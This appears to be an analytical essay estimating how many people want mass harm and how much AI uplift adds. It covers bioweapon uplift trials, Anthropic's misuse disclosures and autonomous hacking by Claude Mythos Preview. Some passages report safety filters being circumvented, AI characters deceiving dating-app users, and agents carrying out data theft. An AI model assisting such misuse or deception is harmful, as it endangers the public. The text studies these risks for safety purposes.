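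In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues estimated how many people score high. They used samples of about 5,000 people each in the United States and Britain and just over 1,000 each in Canada and Australia, and sorted respondents into four groups by their pattern of answers.

| Group | US | UK | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low chaos: disagree with nearly everything | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
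| Rebuilders: would tear down institutions to build better ones | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Medium chaos: answer near the middle throughout | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| High chaos: agree with nearly everything | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% |

Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* reports that about 15% of Americans want chaos. That matches the rebuilders and the high-chaos group combined, so about two-thirds of these people may mainly want new institutions. The researchers told PsyPost that a considerable fraction of chaos-seekers imagine rebuilding society without violence.

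The high-chaos group is more alarming. On a seven-point scale, its members averaged about 6 on every statement, including one about fantasising that a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start over. If 5% of American adults meant that, they would number about 13 million.

There are good reasons to think that most of them don't. Some people answer surveys carelessly or as a joke, and anyone who ticks "agree" for every statement will land in the high-chaos group. Arceneaux and colleagues set their medium-chaos group mostly aside, partly because its American and British members tended to admit that they did not take surveys seriously. Petersen and colleagues added two statements with the opposite meaning and got a very similar spread of scores, which makes automatic agreement a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out joking. When the Pew Research Center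 asked people on an online opt-in panel whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes.

A few false answers hardly matter when a survey measures something common, but they ruin an estimate of something very rare. If one person in a million wanted to destroy civilisation, a survey of 5,000 people would almost certainly include none of them. But if 1% of respondents said as a joke that they wanted to, the survey would record 50 false positives.

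Even an honest answer may be a poor guide to what someone would do. People can fantasise about a natural disaster without intending to cause one, and agreeing with a statement takes a second, while an attack might take years and kill the attacker. The main behaviour that Petersen and colleagues tried to predict was willingness to share nasty political rumours. Need for chaos did predict that, but being willing to share rumours is very different from being willing to commit mass murder.

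Surveys about cruelty have produced even higher figures. *What is malevolence?* reports that over 16% of more than 37,000 respondents agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", though "some people" could mean an ex-husband or a boss. The essay on fanaticism describes a survey in six countries that asked people whether, if they could, they would create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 7–11% agreed, also chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 16–23% did. The researchers warn that answers to such abstract questions are notoriously unreliable, and they analysed only 1,084 of their 3,082 respondents because the rest did not meet the inclusion criteria.

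Researchers who survey people about human extinction tend to ask how they feel about it, not whether they would cause it. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* covers five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, who considered preventing extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample whether they would end humanity if they could. The answers might not be reliable anyway, because some people would be joking.

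### Who would want to?

Another approach is to study people who have said they want to cause such harm. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complained that researchers on existential risk had hardly discussed who would destroy the world if they could. Torres separates agents who would do it on purpose from those who would do it by accident. IEET's *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* gives an early version of Torres's list of deliberate destroyers, which begins with AI itself. The human types in Torres's work are religious believers who want to bring on the apocalypse, radical environmentalists who see humanity as a disease, people whose moral theory favours extinction as a way to end suffering, and individuals with a personal hatred of everyone, like some school shooters.

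*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines a future in which the wish to destroy humanity becomes common. Some people want to punish humanity for its crimes, some want AI to make a fresh start without us, and others want to end human suffering or to feel powerful. The scenario doesn't show how many people feel this way now. The paper mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, but that movement asks people to stop having children and doesn't propose killing anyone.

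Several of these motives are moral, which is a problem for Persson and Savulescu's plan to make people less dangerous by making them more altruistic. In *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, Torres argues that the treatment could make some kinds of malicious agent more dangerous and others less so. Someone who wants to end all life because it contains suffering would presumably not become less dangerous by feeling other people's pain more strongly. Such a person may also have no history of violence for a background check to find.

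Torres has also compiled a list of real people who expressed a wish to wipe out humanity. The philosopher Simon Knutsson objected that it leaves out people who have kept quiet about having this wish or a morality that implies it. The list therefore gives only the minimum number of such people.

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a 2024 paper by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, proposes that researchers study Bostrom's apocalyptic residual more closely. Ćirković objects to treating the residual as a fixed list of villains, because people join and leave it, and asks which experiences push them in. He argues that totalitarianism creates a significant fraction of its members. The title refers to a physicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in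 which governments expand surveillance to catch such people and embitter more people by doing so.

The idea is plausible, but a novel is poor evidence for it, and Ćirković offers no count of real attackers with this history. Bostrom expected little from shrinking the residual, but Ćirković thinks it would still gain time. He adds that some attacks probably need a minimum number of people working together, so shrinking the residual could help more than Bostrom expected.

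### The case of Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a large scale and had far more means to do so than most people who want the same. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached a coming apocalypse. US Senate investigators estimated that the sect had about $1 billion in assets and tens of thousands of followers, most of whom knew nothing about its weapons. The few who made the weapons included trained scientists.

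On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. A month later, a truck bomb built by two men with very little money killed 168 people in Oklahoma City.

The sect's biological weapons programme went worse. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls it the most extensive one outside a government uncovered by then, but it failed. *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), describes the sect's difficulties in producing its weapons. It draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

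*CBRN Annotated Bib*, a bibliography on unconventional weapons, notes that some writers cite Aum's difficulties to discount the threat, while others cite Aum to stress it. Both have a point. The sect had money, staff and time but could not produce the disaster it wanted, so lack of skill was a real barrier. But Bleek found that repeated failures did not dissuade the sect, so it would probably have used anything that made the work easier.

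### Why have such attacks been so rare?

After the Tokyo attack, several senior American politicians and political scientists predicted that terrorists would use such weapons to cause mass casualties within five or ten years. Roughly 25 years after Aum was active, these forecasts had not come true (*A review of the question of WMD terrorism*, 2019). There are at least four possible explanations, with different implications for what would happen if AI removed the skill barrier.

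| Why such attacks are rare | What to expect if AI removes the need for skill |
|---|---|
| Few people want to kill on that scale | Attempts stay rare, though more of them succeed |
| Few people are able to | Attempts rise sharply, many of them by people who had never tried before |
| Police and intelligence services catch most plotters | More plots succeed if plotters need fewer helpers and leave fewer traces, unless the AI's developer notices them |
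| Most violent groups have aims that a massacre would defeat | Political groups still hold back, while apocalyptic sects and loners do not |

The last explanation comes from the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins, who argued in the 1970s that terrorists want a lot of people watching more than a lot of people dead. A group that hopes to govern a country needs supporters, and killing thousands at random would lose them. If this is right, a count of the world's terrorists greatly overstates the danger. However, some groups may hold back only because they could not control whom they killed, and they would no longer have that reason if technology gave them control.

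Aum is a clear case of people who wanted to do great harm but mostly couldn't. It also shows the risk of relying on the police, because the sect killed people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and nobody stopped it before it attacked Tokyo. But we can't infer from one sect how common such wishes are. Foiled plots are also hard to count, because governments keep many of them secret and some plotters give up before anyone notices.

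The four explanations can all be partly true. To assess premise 2, we mainly need to separate "few people want to do great harm" from "few people are able to". The obvious way is to look at harm that takes little skill, or that some people already have the skill to do.

### What value of p does the evidence support?

In the earlier formula, p is the share of people with access who try to cause a disaster in a given year. Bleek counted only two known efforts outside governments to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, one by Aum and one by whoever mailed anthrax to American media and politicians in 2001. Two efforts in about 20 years, in a world of some six billion people, put p at about one in 60 billion. Lack of skill still held people back in those years, so p would probably be higher without that barrier. The surveys give 3–10%, which is far too high for a rate of attempts.

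A better estimate comes from drivers, whom Persson and Savulescu use as an example of people who could easily kill. Well over a billion people drive, and deliberate vehicle attacks on crowds probably number in the dozens a year at most, or a few per hundred million drivers. Airline pilots could kill hundreds. Investigators have blamed about half a dozen airliner crashes since 1980 on a pilot's deliberate act, though some of these findings are disputed. With perhaps 200,000 airline pilots working in an average year, that is a little under one case per million pilots per year.

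These are rough estimates, and neither group is a perfect guide. Many of the pilots seem to have wanted mainly to die, and fewer people would presumably kill a million strangers than a planeload, which suggests a lower p for the worst harms. But airlines screen and supervise their pilots, which suggests a higher p for the general public, whom nobody screens. Copycats could raise it further. None of these figures include honest mistakes, which premise 2 also covers.

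On this evidence, p could reasonably be anywhere from about one in a billion to one in 100,000 per year, a ten-thousandfold range. Someone who thinks hardly anybody wants mass death, whatever tools they have, could put it lower still, closer to the rate in the historical record.

Among a billion users, the range implies between one and 10,000 attempts a year. Premise 2 is therefore probably true, but the danger depends heavily on how often attempts succeed. A disaster a year would require nearly every attempt to succeed at the low end of the range, but only one in 10,000 at the high end.

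## How much does AI add to what a harmful individual can do?

Uplift is the extra chance of success that AI gives a person who already has other tools, and it partly determines how often attempts at catastrophe succeed. A chatbot that explains something dangerous provides no uplift if the person would have found the same explanation with a search engine.

### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift studies borrow their method from medical trials. Researchers give two groups the same task, let one use AI, limit the other (the control group) to ordinary internet search, and compare the results. If they assign people at random and the groups are large enough, a clear difference is probably due to the AI. A study without a control group shows much less. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early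 classroom exercise in which non-scientists got worrying biological information from chatbots, but nobody can tell how much of it they would have found without AI.

Most trials recruit novices, because the main fear is that AI will replace years of training. Such trials can't show what AI does for a trained biologist. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, experts will probably gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting more than new basic skills. That could still be more dangerous than the help AI gives novices, since an expert starts much closer to success.

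The choice of task matters even more. The cheapest option is to test participants' knowledge by having them answer questions or solve problems on a computer. Another is to have them write a plan for an attack, which specialists then grade. The plan can cover stages that nobody could ethically test, such as getting hold of materials and avoiding the police, but the graders have to guess whether it would work and whether its author could carry it out. In laboratory trials, researchers can observe what participants are able to do, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material. These trials are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small, and the models are often out of date by the time the results appear. In a reflection on such a trial published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one researcher complained that in-depth studies often don't fit into companies' release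 schedules.

Results also depend on what the AI is compared with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether Reflection's new model Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in planning how to recreate a dangerous virus. The trial covered only one virus, and its results were not statistically significant. This comparison is useful for deciding whether to release Beam, because people can already download Kimi K3. But if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each new model can look harmless while the total uplift over a search engine keeps growing.

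Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, worked with the consultancy Nemesys Insights on one of the more careful studies of written plans, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group planned with AI from the start and another without it. A third planned without AI on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second, which allowed the researchers to separate help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Graders who did not know who had used AI sometimes rated the AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's instructions, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. A model can therefore produce expert-quality instructions without making its users measurably more dangerous, presumably because some of them would have done nearly as well without it.

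### The claim that AI could remove the skill barrier

The best-known statement of the fear that AI will help people make biological weapons is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei. He argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that the two rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career, and so a lot to lose. The disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and patience. Amodei worries that "a genius in everyone's pocket could remove that barrier" by guiding the loner through the work step by step over several weeks, as a technician might talk a customer through a computer repair.

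In terms of the earlier formula, he claims that AI will break a negative correlation between p and q. If he is right, the historical record understates the danger because it comes from a period when the correlation held.

Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested AI might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. He thought models were approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of producing a weapon.

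Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is that the people who would gain most from AI may never use it this way. Most disturbed people lack the patience for a months-long project, and an infectious weapon is hard to aim and may kill its maker. He expects that attacks will not follow as soon as they become possible. But he thinks these obstacles are flimsy protection, since motives change and ideological terrorists can be very patient.

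### Tests on paper and on screen

According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 many test questions no longer distinguished between models. The recent gains were mostly on the hardest tasks, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk.

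Novices can use some of this knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without biology training eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI also beat experts on some tasks, despite the models' safeguards. The sample was small, with ten people from non-scientific backgrounds doing the written and multiple-choice problems and 47 from technical backgrounds doing the programming ones, typically one each.

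AI has shown less of an effect on attack plans. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the research organisation RAND gave some of 15 teams internet access alone and the others internet access plus AI. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the teams' biological attack plans were. The experiment used models from the summer of 2023, which are now very old, and with 15 teams it could have detected only a large effect.

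### What happened in a real laboratory

The strongest evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial that the research group Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, using a harmless virus. One group had only the internet. The other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

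AI gave no visible advantage on the main measure, which was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

However, nine successes are too few to settle much. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, but the work proved far harder than expected. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The results are compatible with AI users being anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely to finish as people without AI.

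Some weaker evidence suggested that AI helped modestly. In a task about keeping cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives some confidence that AI did not have a large effect.

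That is hard to reconcile with a tripling of the chance of success, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. Amodei was also talking about success in several areas relevant to weapons, while Hong and colleagues studied single laboratory tasks. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, someone who needed all three would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The trial is too small to show whether gains multiply in this way.

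Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used AI more heavily did no better in the cell task.

If the novices did poorly because the chatbot gave them bad advice, the next model might help them much more. It might not help much if they were simply clumsy at lab work.

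*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found evidence for the second explanation. It re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks for one task, the first part of which could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had got that part right but only 12 of them finished the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and the conversations showed that the models had often given wrong advice. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). The people who got the first part right may have been more able than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general.

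Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much current models can help a novice, though this finding doesn't show how much better novices would do with them. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials with more capable models.

### Materials, equipment and hands-on skill

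Critics of Amodei's claim argue that information was never the main obstacle, because making a weapon also requires materials, a workspace and practical skill. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, so they did not have to buy materials or set up a workspace, but about 94% still failed to complete the core tasks. A real attacker would have to do all this in secret, make a dangerous agent without falling ill, and then release it effectively, which the trial did not cover. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even though it was well funded.

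Professional scientists' experience partly supports the critics. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* gives a likely reason. Everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations, while the usual tests of AI rely on tidy pictures chosen for scientific papers.

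But these barriers may be lower than they look. The cell task was expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half the novices managed it using only the internet. Materials are not always hard to get either. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that sell custom DNA filled an order containing the genetic sequence of a deadly historical flu virus. When he wrote, American federal law did not require companies to screen for such orders, and he supports requiring it.

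The critics seem to be right about someone acting alone without a laboratory, at least with the models tested so far, but their argument is much weaker for someone who already works in one.

AI's effect also depends on how likely an attempt was to succeed without it. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt without AI has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. Even 10,000 attempts a year would then lead to about one catastrophe a century. Doubling the chance would make it one every 50 years, and multiplying it by a hundred would make it one a year. Trials so far have tested for roughly twofold or threefold effects. They provide little evidence on whether a much better model could produce a hundredfold change, and none on whether more people would try once success seemed possible.

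### What Anthropic found among its own users

Trials use volunteers who mean no harm, so they cannot show who would seek this kind of help in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes five cases in which people used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. To the company's knowledge, no private firm had published such evidence about its own platform before.

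The users in all five cases were working scientists, most of them connected to state-supported research, rather than disturbed loners. The cases involve users in regions that Anthropic does not serve, who hid their locations. The company withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

In the first case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the platform's operator was back within days and later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude also went on to help edit write-ups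 of the research.

In the second case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters on its stronger models limited this work to its weakest ones, and the company judged that those models had provided mostly clerical help.

The filters stopped very little in the other three cases. Opus 5, one of Anthropic's more capable models, drafted a complete grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins with little interference. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons, but these two were experts studying new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological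 weapons* reported that the company "blocked" the scientists. Anthropic did eventually ban accounts, but it did not block most of the work.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these people intended harm. Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can help with vaccines and early warning, and the toxin projects had stated medical goals. One researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the toxin and viral proteins vague in official progress reports, which is suspicious, but scientists also have innocent reasons for secrecy. Hiding their location proves little, since they could not have used Claude otherwise. The scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

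The disclosure is therefore weak evidence about lone attackers and better evidence about trained users, whom the trials have mostly ignored. These users apparently had laboratories too, so the argument that attackers lack hands-on skill hardly applies to them. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its account, because it withheld so much, and it used the cases to argue for trusted access, which it already offers. But it also reported a less alarming finding. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

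### Cyberattack

An AI model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, so materials and manual skill hardly matter. The most striking jump in ability came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance.

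The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports further progress on hacking puzzles and a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn pointed out that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

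Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software, and exploiting it to crash or control the program.

The evidence on exploiting flaws was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured this skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed every time.

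The practical gain in finding flaws was much less certain. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise may be due to spending rather than a better model. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered.

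These results measure what Mythos Preview can do, not uplift, because nobody compared people who had the model with people who did not. The distinction matters less as models become more independent. If a model can carry out an entire attack once someone names the target, the user's skill hardly affects the result, and the uplift for a beginner is nearly everything the model can do.

### Crimes that people have already committed with AI

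Anthropic's September report also describes crimes that did real damage. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. At a technology company, the thieves took more than a terabyte of data, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records, and posted stolen material on a public website to press for a ransom. AI agents did nearly all the work when another suspected affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations.

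In a third case, an app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the apparent users were characters played by Claude, though the studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep matching and messaging. The studio hired real people for video calls, which the AI could not do. Some of the victims had told the characters about serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic gave no figure for the victims' losses.

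These crimes did not require Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, and the criminals used less capable models that were on general sale.

It is harder to say how much of the damage was due to AI. Anthropic believes that people working alone or in small groups carried out campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, given the speed of some of the thefts. But ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and nobody knows what its affiliates would have stolen without AI. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, and it can see only what happens on its own service, so its report would miss criminals who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

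AI may also affect whether people attempt violence. Several threat assessment specialists interviewed by Mother Jones (2026) warned that chatbots can speed up violent thinking as well as planning, partly because getting technical information makes a troubled person feel powerful. The magazine also describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a man to kill his 83-year-old mother. OpenAI denies that its products cause harm, and a lawsuit does not establish that they do. But if the specialists are right, AI can raise p as well as q, and an uplift trial with ordinary volunteers would not detect the rise in p.

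### Comparing the three dangers

| | Fraud | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage in the cases above | At least 25,000 people deceived in two weeks | Millions of records stolen, and hundreds of organisations affected | No known attack with AI |
| Plausible worst case | Very large financial losses and much distress, spread over many victims | Long failures of essential services, with some deaths | Millions of deaths |
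| Evidence that AI adds much | Clear for the number of victims one group can reach; no reliable total for losses | Strong for what models can do; no controlled comparison of criminals with and without AI | Large gains on computer tasks; little or no measured gain for novices in the laboratory, with 2025 models |

The evidence is weakest for the uses of AI that could do the most harm. This is partly unavoidable, because fraud and hacking happen every day and their victims can be counted, while a single successful biological attack could be the catastrophe everyone wants to prevent.

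Fraud matters least of the three to the argument from distrust. It could cost a great deal in total, but one more fraudster does limited damage, and societies already live with many. Cyberattack comes closer to premise 1, which requires a model that lets one person or a small group cause enormous harm, though the documented damage has been mainly theft and extortion. Biology would fit the premise best if AI could take a novice through the whole process. The laboratory evidence doesn't show that it can, but that evidence comes from models more than a year old, which failed partly because they gave bad advice that newer models no longer give.

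Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by repeating Active Site's trial with current models and more participants, and by running similar trials with people who already have some laboratory training. Trials with trained people would be particularly useful because the scientists in Anthropic's five cases were not novices.

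## Does giving everyone the same tools help attackers or defenders?

Uplift trials measure how much AI helps a would-be attacker. But when everyone has access to a model, so do the people trying to stop the attack, who far outnumber the attackers. According to premise 4 of the argument from distrust, these defenders still cannot reliably prevent or repair the harm.

Whether giving everyone the same tools helps attackers or defenders depends on the offence-defence balance, which *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes as the relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks. One measure is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a defence of a given cost. If it takes $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, defenders have the advantage, and if it takes $10,000, attackers do. The balance can differ for every kind of attack and every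 pair of opponents, so AI has no single offence-defence balance.

Decent people outnumber malicious ones, but that helps only if their work protects others. When a programmer fixes a flaw in a web browser, the fix protects everyone who installs the update, so one well-meaning person can undo the work of many attackers. But someone who learns a great deal about biological viruses from a chatbot does very little to protect a neighbour from catching one.

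### A program with a hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when both sides invest more, which is roughly what happens when everyone gets a better AI model. In their software example, a program contains N security flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them separately. Attackers find A flaws and defenders find D. A flaw is useful to attackers only if defenders have missed it. Defenders miss a share 1 − D/N of all the flaws, so the number attackers can expect to use is

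A × (1 − D/N)

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws, assuming attackers and defenders find the same number. The last column adds to the original model the possibility that defenders find a flaw but fail to fix it in time. The one-in-four figure is invented.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders fix one in four in time |
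|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 10 |
| 50 | 25 | about 44 |
| 90 | 9 | about 70 |
| 100 | 0 | 75 |

In the middle column, more searching by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives attackers more flaws that nobody has fixed. When both search thoroughly, defenders miss very little. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. But defenders have to be very thorough to benefit fully. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, attackers can still expect to have about one unfixed flaw, and one may be enough to break in.

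In the last column, defenders never catch up. If they fix fewer than half of their discovered flaws in time, attackers gain from every increase in searching until both sides have found everything. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), which models flaws as a queue waiting for repair, also treats finding and fixing as separate bottlenecks. In one of its scenarios, defenders get much better at fixing flaws but not at finding them, and attackers overtake them.

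The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised search tools might lead both sides to the same flaws. This would favour defenders, because they can fix any flaw they also know about. This is a good argument for giving everyone the same tools, provided that defenders use them.

### Why openness has often helped defenders in software

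Defenders have several advantages in software. They own the system, so they can examine parts of it that outsiders cannot see. They can test a program before releasing it, when attackers cannot yet target it. And once they understand a flaw, they can usually remove it permanently.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws in software are hard to keep secret anyway and knowing about them prompts programmers to fix them. An army has no such reason to publish a map of its landmines, since it would learn little from outsiders' comments.

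The best precedent is the automated tools that programmers have used for years to find software flaws on a scale no human could match, which the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, but they became standard equipment for defenders without any government having to restrict them. Defenders funded most of their development and could use them better because they had deeper access to their own systems.

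Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions in computer security were rough. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Fuzzers are also an imperfect precedent for AI, because they typically report only that a program has crashed, and turning the crash into a working attack takes skill. A model like Claude Mythos Preview can also exploit the flaws it finds, so an attacker needs much less skill.

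In a more recent success, Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and fixed them all in one release. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expensive human effort looking for a single flaw, while defenders had to protect everything. If AI makes every flaw cheap to find, that advantage shrinks. Mozilla adds that "the defects are finite", which is also an assumption of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

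A footnote to Mozilla's post weakens this claim. If AI writes more and more code that no human understands, new flaws may appear at least as fast as AI finds old ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave new flaws out of their model, and they think automated searching would decisively favour defenders only if it found flaws faster than new ones appeared.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live systems. Across 23 such contests, according to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while attacking agents broke in 28.3% of the time. The defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant when a defence counted as successful only if it kept the system running and prevented every intrusion. *Cybersecurity AI* interprets this as near-parity, but 23 contests are too few to show that the two sides are equal. The results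 count against the idea that AI must favour attackers. They are weaker evidence about ordinary organisations, because every defender in the contests had an AI agent working on the problem, and most schools do not.

### When defenders find flaws faster than they can fix them

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Many defenders can't do this. Anthropic (2026) says that by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which often depend on volunteers. It knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about one in eight. The true share is probably higher, since some of the reports were recent and projects don't always announce a fix. Users also have to install a patch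 before it protects them.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several maintainers of these projects said in the spring that they were already badly overstretched, and that some asked the company to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies were faster because they were fixing their own code. In three weeks, business customers used a weaker Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws.

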